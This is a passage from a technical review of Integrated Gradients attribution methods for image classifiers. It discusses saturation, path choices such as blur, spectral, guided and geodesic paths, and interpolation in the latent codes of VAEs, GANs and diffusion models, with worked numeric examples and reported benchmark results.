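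Saturation can make an attribution noisy even when the images are natural. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the straight path where the score had completed 90% of its rise from baseline to input. They computed an attribution for each part, using 2,500 ImageNet pictures, three networks and 200 steps. The baseline was zero in each network's input scale, which looks grey.

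By completeness, the early attributions must sum to 90% of the total and the late ones to 10%. The late attributions still had the larger vector length (the square root of the summed squares), because their positive and negative values mostly cancel in the sum but each still marks a pixel on the map.

| Network | Position on the path where the score completes 90% of its rise | Length of late attribution ÷ early attribution | Faithfulness of early part | Faithfulness of late part |
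|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

The faithfulness score is the area between two curves of the network's output, one recorded while removing the highest-ranked pixels first and the other while removing the lowest-ranked first. A larger area means that the ranking better matches the pixels' effect on the output. For every network, the full IG map scored between the two parts. The late part also looked noisier and changed more under slight input noise. For Inception-v3, the late part's cosine similarity to the full map was 0.88, compared with 0.63 for the early part, so the full map depends more on the images after the score has flattened.

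If unnatural images were the main source of noise, the result should have been the reverse, because the late images are closest to the photograph. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives an even more extreme example, in which gradients taken just 2% of the way along the path, where the image is almost blank, produced what the paper describes as an excellent explanation of the prediction, while those from the flat region were poor. That is a visual judgement of one example. The faithfulness test of Miglani and colleagues is broader, but it may favour the early part of the path because it removes pixels by setting them to the baseline grey, which gives the test images something in common with those at the start of the path.

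### Steep slopes that leave the score unchanged

The score can stay flat along the path even when the gradient is large, as long as the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the path.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) plots the score's rate of change along the path and the length of the gradient for a photograph. From about 0.3 of the way along the path to its end, the score barely changed, but the gradient stayed large. Its length was an order of magnitude greater than the rate of change along the path. The gradients at different steps were correlated, so they did not average out, and irrelevant pixels accumulated attribution. The researchers explain this by the shape of the classifier's output surface, which has images with very high and very low scores close to the path. They propose using the classifier to choose a path that avoids steep regions.

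In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) split each step into a movement along the gradient and a movement perpendicular to it, and treat the attributions from the perpendicular movement as noise. That movement leaves the score unchanged, to a first approximation, but still adds to the attributions of individual pixels. If the gradient is (2, 1) and the step is (1, 1), for example, IG attributes 2 to the first pixel and 1 to the second. The movement along the gradient is (1.2, 0.6) and contributes 2.4 and 0.6. The perpendicular movement is (−0.2, 0.4) and contributes −0.4 and 0.4, which sum to zero. IDGI discards these last two contributions.

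The word "noise" is questionable here. If the classifier is the linear function 2x₁ + x₂ and both pixels rise from 0 to 1, their correct attributions are 2 and 1, but discarding the perpendicular movement changes them to 2.4 and 0.6. The modified method can even give attribution to a pixel whose value never changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer satisfies linearity, the rule that the attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. They reply that real networks are not linear.

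They report large improvements across 11 ImageNet classifiers and three path methods. A re-examination, *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024), found that the improvement mostly held for MobileNetV2 and the ResNet family but failed for some path methods, and that the modified method was more sensitive to step size. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) lists step size, saturation and the choice of path as weaknesses of IG, and notes that the error can be large where the gradient changes sharply.

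These problems can all occur on natural images. The misleading gradient for the reflex camera, for instance, came from the photograph itself. The split that Yang and colleagues propose applies to any path, including a decoded one.

These explanations partly overlap with the argument about the manifold. Saturation and steep slopes describe where the gradient is large but nearly perpendicular to the path. One possible reason it is large there is that training leaves it free to vary in directions normal to the manifold. If so, replacing pixel blends with decoded images would not remove the noise, since the gradient's normal component is present on the manifold too.

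### How to separate unnaturalness from saturation

On a straight path, naturalness and saturation usually increase together as the image approaches the photograph. To separate their effects on the gradients, an experiment would have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

Decoded digits like those of Bordt and colleagues would make it possible to separate the effect of unnatural images from that of saturation. Each training image would contain a decoded digit and, beside it, a small square whose brightness alone determines the class. The score would change quickly when the brightness is near the boundary between the classes and be flat when it is far from the boundary. The digit can be either a natural one, decoded from a single code, or the pixel average of two different digits. It is always irrelevant to the label, so gradient on its pixels counts as noise. Comparing this noise between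 natural and averaged digits at the same brightness of the square would measure the effect of unnaturalness, and comparing it between flat and changing scores for the same digits would measure the effect of saturation.

To adapt this test to photographs, researchers could train a second copy of a classifier on the pixel blends as well, so that the blends are no longer unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity caused the gradient noise, the noise should shrink. The extra training might also change where the score flattens, so researchers would have to compare the two classifiers on images where their scores change equally fast along the path.

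None of the studies described so far ran an experiment of this kind, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Zaher and colleagues list saturation, steep gradients and perpendicular movement as competing explanations for IG's noise, and they cite the work of Bordt and Srinivas as their reason for following the manifold. But they replace the whole path, which can change both naturalness and saturation. The split by Miglani and colleagues comes closest, and it suggests that the late images' saturation does more damage than the early images' unnaturalness. But with a grey baseline, the early images are low-contrast copies of the photograph, so the result does not extend to double exposures.

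## Other paths that stay in pixel space

Completeness holds on any sufficiently smooth path from baseline to input, so researchers can change the intermediate images without changing the total attribution, and they don't need a latent code to do it. Some methods build these images from the input itself, while others use the classifier's gradients or other examples in the data. Few try to make the images look natural.

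### Sharpening a blurred copy

Instead of fading in from black, Blur IG (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, *Attribution in Scale and Space*) starts from a copy of the photograph so blurred that no useful information remains, and reduces the blur until the photograph is sharp. It uses Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve of width σ.

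This path differs from IG with a blurred baseline. Take a row of seven pixels with one bright bar, and let one round of blurring replace each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's:

sharp: (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

blurred once: (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0)

blurred twice: (0, 0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25, 0.06, 0)

The midpoint of the straight line from the twice-blurred row to the sharp one is (0, 0.03, 0.13, 0.69, 0.13, 0.03, 0), a sharp bar in a faint haze. Blur IG instead passes through the once-blurred row, which has a single soft bar, as in a slightly out-of-focus photograph. Training sets do contain such photographs, so the images late in the path are fairly plausible, but the heavily blurred ones at the start are much less so.

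The path also affects which pixels are given credit. Under Gaussian blur, a pixel changes in proportion to its difference from the average of its immediate neighbours, so Blur IG favours outlines. Xu and colleagues describe this as a bias towards shape, in contrast to IG's bias towards colour. The blur path also shows how much detail a classifier needs. The score for "steel arch bridge" rose mostly between σ = 6 and σ = 3, while recognising "maltese dog" required the finer detail that appears below σ = 3.

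Their main argument for Gaussian blur is that it only removes structure. They require that, as the blur increases, no local peak in brightness rises and no local dip falls. Lindeberg showed in 1990 that, among symmetric blurs that combine consistently across scales, only the Gaussian satisfies this. Dimming towards black deepens the dips but creates no new ones. Mixing in noise creates new peaks and dips, which the researchers blame for stray attributions around a starfish. Removing structure doesn't guarantee a natural image, since the result can still look unlike anything in the training set.

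They tested naturalness separately, using the classifier's labels. For 50 correctly classified images from each of 100 classes, they recorded the last wrong label on the path and counted the steps between it and the right label in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. They assumed that a more natural path would pass through more closely related classes. The average distance was 8.59 steps for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. The gap was significantly greater than 0.25 steps, but only narrowly, with a t-value of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660. Blur IG also beat IG with a black baseline, but the paper gives no figure.

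Distance in WordNet is a loose measure of how natural an image looks. On the blur path, images of lemons most often passed through "ping-pong ball", which resembles a lemon but is far from it in the WordNet tree. On the straight path, they most often passed through "jackfruit", which is closer to lemon in the tree.

### Adding the difference image piece by piece

Spectral IG also goes from coarse to fine, but without blurring. It takes the difference image Δ = x − b and treats each colour channel as a table of numbers. Singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum:

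Δ = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each term is a pattern whose rows are all multiples of the same row, and σᵢ (here a singular value, not a blur width) measures its strength. The sum of the k strongest terms is as close to Δ, in squared pixel difference, as any sum of k such patterns can be.

Switching each term on abruptly would make the path jump, so the method fades the terms in over overlapping intervals. At the default setting, the strongest term grows from zero to full strength between t = 0 and t = 0.4, a term half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest terms between 0.6 and 1. Another setting fades in all the terms together, which gives the straight-line path of ordinary IG.

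*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* acknowledges that this order ranks patterns by strength, and that stronger patterns tend to be coarser in natural images, but not always. For example, a vertical stripe needs one term, but a one-pixel-wide diagonal line across a square image needs as many terms as there are rows, all equally strong. The method therefore fades in the whole diagonal at once, as ordinary IG would.

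The partial sums need not be valid images either. Take a two-by-two image with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), where 1 is white, and a black baseline. The strongest term alone has rows (1.17, 0.72) and (0.72, 0.45), so one pixel is brighter than white and the black pixel is now grey. In a photograph, the first few terms look like smeared horizontal and vertical bands. They approximate the photograph well in squared error, but the paper does not claim that this makes the attributions more faithful.

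### Moving the least sensitive pixels first

Guided IG uses the classifier's gradients to keep pixels from moving while their gradients are large but irrelevant. Ideally Kapishnikov and colleagues would choose the path that minimises

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)| dt

which adds up every contribution without letting positive and negative ones cancel. Finding that path would require knowing the classifier's output everywhere, so they approximate it one step at a time:

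1. Set the current image to the baseline and all attributions to zero.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
4. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add each pixel's gradient times its movement to its attribution.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the image equals the input.

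Guided IG moves pixels with large gradients later, when their gradients may have shrunk. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Here x₂ affects the score only while x₁ is strictly between 0 and 1, so setting x₂ to 0 in the input leaves the score at 1. Ordinary IG still gives each pixel ½. At the baseline, the partial derivatives are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Guided IG moves x₂ first. The derivative for x₂ stays at 0 throughout that move, so x₂ gets no credit and x₁ then gets the full credit of 1.

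The same rule can go wrong when both pixels matter. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 0.01x₁, with the same endpoints. The pixels are almost interchangeable, and ordinary IG gives them 0.51 and 0.50. Guided IG again moves x₂ first, because its derivative is 0 and x₁'s is 0.01, so x₁ gets all the credit, 1.01, and x₂ gets none. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that exactly interchangeable pixels get equal credit, but a tiny difference between two pixels can give one of them all of it.

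The Guided IG paper also tests the method on closed loops, which start and end at the same image. It defines the correct attribution as the average over all possible paths. For a loop, this average is zero for every pixel, because each path has a reverse that cancels it. The test used 50 random loops for each of 200 ImageNet images, and each loop passed through two other points. Guided IG's mean squared error was between about a fifth and a quarter of IG's on two networks, and slightly over a quarter on a third network.

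The result depends on the shape of the loop, however. If the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and back, ordinary IG gives exactly zero because it returns along the same line. In the example with nearly interchangeable pixels, Guided IG attributes all of the change in output to x₁ on the way out. On the way back, with small steps, it stays close to the diagonal and subtracts about half of that change from each pixel's attribution, leaving about 0.51 for x₁ and −0.51 for x₂. The test also favours methods that produce smaller attributions overall, which Guided IG does by design.

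### Where those steps lead

With a black baseline, IG passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, while Guided IG passes through versions in which some pixels have their final values and others are still black. In one example from Kapishnikov and colleagues, the surroundings of a flower pot appear before the pot does.

Kim and colleagues argue from geometry that such steps leave the data manifold. Their Proposition 3.1 uses a surface's reach, τ, which limits how sharply the surface can bend and how closely it can approach itself. For a circle, the reach is the radius. If a short step of length s begins and ends on the surface, the part of it perpendicular to the tangent space is at most s²/(2τ). Under the proposition, a step ends off the surface if s is at most τ/2 and the perpendicular part exceeds s²/τ. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a step of length 0.1 at 30° to the tangent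 has a perpendicular part of 0.05, which exceeds the threshold of 0.01, so the step leaves the circle.

The proposition's conclusion follows from its premises, but Kim and colleagues assume the most important premise, that the perpendicular part is large enough. It is plausible that moving some pixels while freezing the rest will rarely match a natural change, but they do not derive this for photographs.

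The proposition also assumes that the step starts on the manifold, so once one step has left the manifold, the proposition no longer applies to the next. To cover the whole path, Kim and colleagues bound the final distance from the manifold by the sum of the steps' perpendicular parts plus a term for curvature. This upper bound limits how far the path can drift but does not show that it drifts far.

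A straight blend can have the same problem, since it is not generally tangent to the manifold either and the same inequality can apply to it. Between two photographs, both methods can leave the manifold, and the proposition does not show which goes further. With a black baseline, though, the straight line stays inside the set of natural images if that set includes dimmed copies of photographs, while the speckled images of Guided IG fall outside it.

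Kapishnikov and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Because no pixel reverses direction, the total movement across all pixels is the same as on the straight line, but the path's Euclidean length can be up to √n times that of the line, or 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour image. To keep the path close to the line, they divide the line into segments and run Guided IG within each one, so that the path returns to the line at every division point, or anchor. Their suggested default is 20 anchors, and on their retina classifier Guided IG beat ordinary IG only with anchors. But Kim and colleagues object that anchors return the path to the line that Guided IG was meant to avoid, including any steep regions on it.

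### Geometry taken from the classifier

Guided IG takes its path one step at a time. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, instead look for the shortest path as a whole, under a measure of distance that depends on the classifier. In their method, Geodesic IG, the length of a path is

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)| dt

The sum inside the bars is the rate at which the score changes, so L is the total amount by which the score rises and falls along the path. Guided IG's objective takes the absolute value of each pixel's term before summing.

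The paper illustrates the idea with points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The output of a small network trained to separate them is nearly flat except at the boundary, so points deep inside the same crescent have almost the same score and should have similar attributions. IG gave them dissimilar attributions because the straight line from the baseline to some of the points ran mostly through the steep region at the boundary. Geodesic IG gave consistently high attributions to points far from the boundary.

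This definition does not determine a unique path. Every path has a length of at least |f(x) − f(b)|, and any path on which the score never reverses direction has exactly that length. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the curve (t, t²) are both shortest paths, but they split the credit differently. Movement perpendicular to the gradient also adds no length, however steep the gradient is, even though such movement is one of the suspected sources of noise. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that shortest paths are not unique in flat regions. The result therefore depends heavily on the search procedure. For data with few dimensions, they look for a route through a network of sampled points. For images, they optimise a continuous path to avoid large gradients.

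They also propose an axiom that the absolute attributions must sum to |f(x) − f(b)|, so that positive and negative attributions cannot cancel. They state that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic. A linear model shows that this claim needs further conditions. For f = 2x₁ − x₂ with the same endpoints, every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 3, but the score changes by only 1. The cancellation is correct here because x₂ lowers the score.

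FRInGe, the method of Martino and Tschiatschek, begins with the classifier's predictions instead of an image. Its path runs from the prediction for the photograph to a reference prediction that gives every class the same probability. To find the intermediate predictions, the method takes the square root of each probability, which places every prediction on a sphere of radius 1, and follows the shortest arc. For example, with two classes and a prediction of (0.98, 0.02) for the photograph, the halfway prediction to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.80, 0.20), whereas a plain average would give (0.74, 0.26).

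The method must then find images that produce these predictions. Starting from the photograph, it changes the pixels so that the classifier's output moves towards the next prediction on the arc. The update direction v solves

(G + λI)v = g

where g is the gradient of the mismatch between the current and the desired prediction, and G measures how strongly small pixel changes affect the predictions. The term λI keeps the equation solvable where the classifier barely responds. The method also limits how far the prediction and the pixels may move in one step, and it penalises rough changes to the image. It computes attributions for the resulting series of images in the usual way. They sum to the score difference between the photograph and the last image reached, even if the prediction for that image is not quite uniform.

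These images are photographs altered until the classifier becomes unsure. If a tiny adversarial change can lower the score, a person may see almost no difference between the last image and the original photograph. The smoothness penalties discourage the finest adversarial patterns, but the method doesn't compare the images with real photographs. Geodesic IG doesn't either, and its path can move freely through regions where the classifier's output is flat, whether or not they contain natural images.

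### Passing through observed examples

Real examples can also serve as points on the path. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) does this for a classifier of Parkinson's disease that combines brain scans with genetic data. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each genetic variant, and the network turns each count into a learned vector. It has no vector for half a copy, so the path must run through the space of these vectors. The method links each person in the training data to those with the most similar genotypes, finds the shortest chain from a healthy person to the patient, and joins its members with straight segments.

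Everyone on the chain is a real person, but the points between them match no observed genotype. Niwarthana and colleagues also note that the method gains little if a patient's nearest neighbour is no closer than the baseline. Photographs would probably have this problem, because few have a near-duplicate in the training set and only close neighbours blend well.

A curved path can give credit to a feature that has the same value at both ends. In this study, that could happen if a variant differed along the chain even though the patient and the baseline have the same number of copies. Niwarthana and colleagues exclude chains that allow this, but Salek and Enguehard count similar behaviour as an advantage. In one of their examples, IG with a black baseline gives no credit to the black jets in a photograph. Geodesic IG gives them credit because its curved path can brighten a black pixel and then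 darken it again. Whether such credit is appropriate depends on whether black represents missing information or is itself evidence for the jets.

### A flow between noise and photographs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, use a generative model that works directly on pixels. Their model, a rectified flow, learns how to turn random noise into images. For each training example, it receives a blend of a noise image z₀ and a photograph z₁,

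(1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁

and learns to predict the direction from one to the other, z₁ − z₀. Different pairs can produce similar blends, so the network learns an average of their directions, and the resulting paths usually curve.

To explain a photograph, the method runs the flow backwards until it reaches a noise-like image, which becomes that photograph's baseline. It then runs the flow forwards, stores the images along the way, replaces the last one with the original photograph, and adds up the gradients. The paper also proves that, once the path is fixed, the standard path integral is the only rule that meets certain conditions.

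They justify the path by optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the smallest total squared distance moved. Suppose two noise images have the values 0 and 1, and two photographs have the values 2 and 3. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives a total of 4 + 4 = 8, while the opposite pairing gives 9 + 1 = 10, so the first is better. The shortest route between the members of each pair is then a straight line.

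Zhang and colleagues point out that, in the ideal case, the method is the same as IG with a baseline matched to each photograph. The intermediate images are the photograph under gradually fading noise. The researchers say they do not claim that this path stays on a data manifold, and they note that images more structured than a pixel blend would not prove that it does.

The learned flow only approximates this ideal. In a ten-dimensional test with a known solution, its first version was 22% above the optimum. Retraining it on the pairs it had produced, a procedure called reflow, reduced the excess to about 0.2%. For real images the optimum is unknown, but the learned paths were only 2.3% longer than a straight line on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% longer on CelebA-HQ, a collection of faces. A path 1.1% longer than the straight line can still stray from it by up to about 7% of the distance between its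 ends.

Reflow made the attributions much more stable. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the rank correlation between attribution maps rose from 0.66 to 0.88, and a standard measure of image similarity between the maps rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The average transport cost fell by only about 5%, less than its spread, so it is unclear whether lower cost explains the improvement. Ordinary IG with a fixed baseline needs no trained flow, so its attributions don't vary with a flow's training seed. The main image benchmarks used the less stable flow from before reflow.

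Zhang and colleagues tested faithfulness by deletion, replacing the highest-ranked pixels first and tracking the classifier's score. A lower result is better. When they replaced pixels with zeros on CIFAR-10, the flow scored 0.456, IG scored 0.670, and a path from a diffusion model scored 0.444. On CelebA-HQ the scores were much closer, at 0.184 for the flow, 0.188 for IG and 0.175 for the diffusion path. The standard deviations were close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.3 on CelebA-HQ, so the scores varied widely around these averages.

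The flow changes both the baseline and the path, so the researchers also ran IG along the straight line from the flow's baseline on a subset of CIFAR-10. The table includes insertion, a metric that adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Higher insertion scores are better.

| Baseline and route | Deletion with black | Deletion with blur | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG's original baseline, straight line | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
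| Flow's baseline, flow's path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Flow's baseline, straight line | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

Changing the baseline while keeping the line straight improved all three scores. Replacing that line with the flow's curved path made both deletion scores slightly worse and the insertion score slightly better. The paper doesn't report the spread of these figures, so the differences between the last two rows may be due to chance. In this test, the benefit of the generative model came from the baseline, and its curved path added no consistent advantage.

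## How interpolation in a latent code works and where it fails

The flow of Zhang and colleagues starts from noise images with as many values as the photograph. Latent interpolation moves through a much shorter code. To get from a baseline b to an input x with an encoder E and a decoder D:

1. Encode both images, which gives the codes z₀ = E(b) and z₁ = E(x).
2. Move between the codes, usually in a straight line: z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁.
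3. Decode each point: γ(t) = D(z(t)).

In the example of the one-pixel bar, let the code be a single number p, the position of the bar. The decoder gives pixel i the brightness 1 − |i − p|, or 0 where that is negative. The images a and b have the codes 2 and 6. The code halfway between them is 4, which decodes to

D(4) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

A person would draw this image, but pixel averaging cannot produce it. The code 4.5 gives (0, 0, 0, ½, ½, 0, 0), a single bar spread evenly over two pixels, so the bar slides across the row as the code changes.

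The code must also describe the baseline, but no position decodes to a black image. Adding a second entry for brightness solves this, because a bar of brightness 0 is black at any position. The encoder must still assign the black image a position. If it assigns 4, the path to a runs from (4, 0) to (2, 1) and passes through (3, ½). That point decodes to a half-bright bar at the third pixel, which is dark in both the baseline and a. With a black baseline, a latent path can therefore move the bar, while a pixel blend only brightens it in place.

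### The decoder's Jacobian

By the chain rule, the direction of the decoded path in pixel space is

γ′(t) = J(z(t)) · z′(t)

where J is the decoder's Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives ∂Dᵢ/∂zⱼ with one row per pixel value and one column per code entry. Each column is itself an image, which shows how every pixel changes when one code entry rises slightly. For a bar between the fourth and fifth pixels, the only column is (0, 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). Raising p dims one pixel and brightens its neighbour at the same rate. The pixel blend from a to b moves in the direction (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) throughout, which brightens a pixel four places away from the bar.

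For a code of 512 numbers and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the decoder's Jacobian has 150,528 rows and 512 columns. Each column is a pattern of pixel changes tangent to the set of images that the decoder can produce. However the code moves, the pixels can change only in combinations of these patterns. Bordt and colleagues could therefore obtain exact tangent spaces from a decoder's derivatives.

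The patterns vary from one code to another, and that lets the path bend. If the decoder is linear, they are the same everywhere, and

D((1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁) = (1 − t)D(z₀) + t·D(z₁)

which is a pixel blend of the two decoded endpoints. So encoding and decoding do not by themselves prevent double exposures. The decoder also has to be nonlinear between the two codes, in a way that resembles natural change.

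### Where the codes come from

A VAE's encoder returns a mean and a spread for each image, which define a normal distribution over codes. Training draws a code from this distribution, decodes it, and minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as the distribution departs from a standard normal. Because the drawn code varies, nearby codes have to decode to similar images. The penalty pulls the codes of different images towards each other, which leaves less empty space between them. Interpolation usually uses the mean as the image's code.

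*Soft-IntroVAE* (Daniel and Tamar, 2020) explains that the two parts of this objective conflict. Giving reconstruction more weight makes the copies more accurate but lets the codes drift away from the standard bell curve, while giving the penalty more weight makes the samples more varied but the copies worse.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Its images tend to be sharper than a VAE's, but it has no encoder. To find the code of a photograph x, one starts from a random code z and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce ‖x − G(z)‖², where G is the generator. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Egan, Zhang and Shen, 2018) reports that parts of the code often get stuck at values that no small change improves.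 The searches took 20,000 steps and 70 to 75 seconds per image. The test images came from the generator itself, so each had an exact code, which a photograph may not have.

Searching for an image's latent code can still give consistent results. Dravid and colleagues searched for codes that matched both a medical scan's pixels and the classifier's output for it. Searches from different random starts ended at similar codes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.965 for brain scans and 0.994 for chest X-rays. An encoder can instead be trained together with the generator, but Egan and colleagues note that the resulting codes often lose important content. Daniel and Tamar train a VAE's own encoder to tell real images from generated ones, and show smooth transitions between faces.

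Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion contain a different kind of autoencoder. *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space* (Luhman and Luhman, 2023) describes its code as a grid in which each cell covers a square patch 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses patches of 8 by 8 pixels and four numbers per cell, so a 512 by 512 colour image becomes 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many as its pixel values.

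Such a grid mostly records what is at each place, whereas the single number in the bar example records where the bar is. In *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, Landolsi and Kahl (2025) shifted the values in the top quarter of a grid just before decoding, and only that part of the picture changed. If two bars fall in different cells, the average of their grids will probably decode to two weak bars, much like the pixel average.

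*Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) found that straight lines between the VAE codes of two faces gave coherent pictures when the faces had the same structure and layout, but implausible ones when the layouts differed. Training can probably reduce this problem. *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages small changes in the code to produce small changes in the image, and it shows smooth transitions from one animal species to another. However, smoothness is a weak test because pixel blends are also perfectly smooth.

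### Straight lines pass through short codes

Suppose a code has d entries, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is d on average, so its length is close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. The average of two independent codes is shorter, with a length of about √(d/2), or 71% of the usual length, just as the average of two unrelated photographs has less contrast.

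*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the example of a code with 100 entries, whose length drops from about 10 to 7 at the midpoint, more than four standard deviations below the average. With 4,096 entries, the length drops from 64 to 45, about 27 standard deviations. A decoder trained on codes drawn from the bell curve has in effect never received one that short.

White's remedy is spherical interpolation, whose general formula is:

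z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · z₀ + sin(tθ) · z₁] / sin θ

θ is the angle between the two codes. For independent codes with many entries, it is close to 90°. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) notes that the cosine of the angle is typically around 1/√d for codes with d entries, which is 0.25 for 16 entries and 0.016 for 4,096. White compared straight lines and arcs between the same endpoints in a GAN's latent space. The images in the middle of the straight lines were poor, and those on the arcs were better.

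That comparison was by eye. In *Revisiting Latent-Space Interpolation via a Quantitative Evaluation Framework*, Mi, He and colleagues (2021) measured the result. They trained VAEs on views of chairs, encoded two views of the same chair, interpolated between the codes, and compared the decoded image with the real view from the angle in between. They used both computer renderings (ShapeNet) and photographs (CO3D). They also tried a growing network of citations between physics papers.

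The comparison included a third rule, normalised interpolation, which divides the point on the straight line by √((1 − t)² + t²). This cancels the shrinkage expected for independent codes without using the angle between them. The table gives the errors, and lower is better.

| Data | Straight line | Spherical | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered chairs | 0.133 | 0.151 | 0.131 |
| Photographed chairs | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.174 |
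| Citation network | 0.956 | 0.932 | 0.938 |

Spherical interpolation did better than the straight line on photographs but worse on renderings, where the straight line and the normalised rule were almost equal. It was the best of the three only on the citation network, where the error measure is different.

Training made a much larger difference. When Mi and colleagues trained the VAE so that interpolated codes decoded to the correct view, the error on renderings fell from 0.131 to 0.056, and to 0.047 when a small network also learned the path. This training requires labelled angles, which ordinary photo collections lack. Mi and colleagues also call their test a proxy, because nothing in usual VAE training makes a straight line correspond to a steady rotation.

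The figure of 71% assumes two independent codes of typical length, but a baseline may have a very different code. Dravid and colleagues use one part of the code for signs of disease. Its entries are all zero for a healthy scan and drawn from a normal distribution for a diseased one. For brain scans this part has 100 entries, so its length during training was either 0 or about 10. Halfway between a healthy scan and a diseased one, its length is 5, about seven standard deviations below the typical length for a diseased scan. Spherical interpolation cannot fix this, because a code of all zeros has no direction. The classifier's output still rose steadily along the path, which suggests that the generator handles these codes, though a steady rise does not show that the scans in between are plausible.

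### Interpolating the noise of a diffusion model

The noise from which a diffusion model would generate an image is another code for that image. Inversion estimates this noise for a real photograph by running the denoising steps in reverse. In Landolsi and Kahl's experiments with Stable Diffusion, interpolating along straight lines between such codes produced washed-out images with little detail, as expected from the length argument.

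How much straight-line interpolation degrades images depends on the model. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) interpolated between random noise codes in diffusion models built on different feature spaces. Straight lines degraded the images from models built on a VAE, but images from the paper's own model stayed natural. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) found that spherical paths gave sharper images than straight ones but did worse than paths that are shortest under a learned distance. The paper scored realism, the directness and evenness of the transitions, and how well the endpoints were preserved. None of these measures directly tests whether the images lie on the data manifold, as the paper acknowledges.

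Some models have both a content code and a noise code. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025), which deals with brain scans, interpolates along a straight line in the content code and along an arc in the noise code. This makes sense, since the length argument depends on the noise being drawn from a normal distribution.

*Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) reports that earlier researchers found even spherical interpolation to perform poorly on the codes of inverted photographs, but not on codes drawn directly from the model's own distribution. Landolsi and Kahl show that inverted codes are not pure noise. They averaged the codes of N images and rescaled the result to the usual length. If the codes were independent noise, this should work equally well for any N, but the generated images degraded as N grew.

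The cause was a small bias shared by the codes. Averaging N codes shrinks the noise by a factor of √N but leaves the bias unchanged, and restoring the length then multiplies both by √N. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, part of the bias could come from the noise schedule, which never quite reaches pure noise and leaves the image's own code in the mixture with a weight of about 0.07. Version 3.5 fixed the schedule, but the problem remained. On a path between two images, the bias is amplified by at most √2, so it should do much less damage than in an average of 50 images. Landolsi and Kahl reduce the bias by interpolating the average value of each channel separately from the rest.

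### Gaps between the codes

A code of normal length can still decode badly. White points out that codes often have more entries than the data need, which leaves "dead zones" that training never reached. *From Points to Spheres* (2025) trained a plain autoencoder, without a VAE's penalty, on handwritten digits. The lines from a 7 to an 8 and from a 3 to an 8 decoded smoothly. But adding larger and larger amounts to eight of the 128 code entries moved the code outside the familiar region, where the digits deteriorated and some outputs turned completely black.

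A plain autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its training images, and its objective doesn't constrain how it decodes the codes in between. *Pythae* (Chadebec, Vincent and Allassonnière, 2022) compared 19 kinds of autoencoder and tested interpolation on digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The less regularised ones "mainly superpose images", especially when the code is long, so they produce a double exposure much like the linear decoder above. VAEs gave smoother transitions. The researchers judged this by eye because they found no suitable metric.

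If natural images of different classes form separate sets, regularisation cannot remove the gaps between those sets. Pulling the codes of different classes closer together only shortens the stretch of latent space between them that decodes to images of neither class.

It also makes the code less informative. In tests by Chadebec and colleagues, a linear classifier given only the code recognised 93.8% of digits with a plain autoencoder and 86.8% with a VAE. They attribute the difference to the VAE's continuous code, which brings the classes closer together.

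### The reconstruction gap

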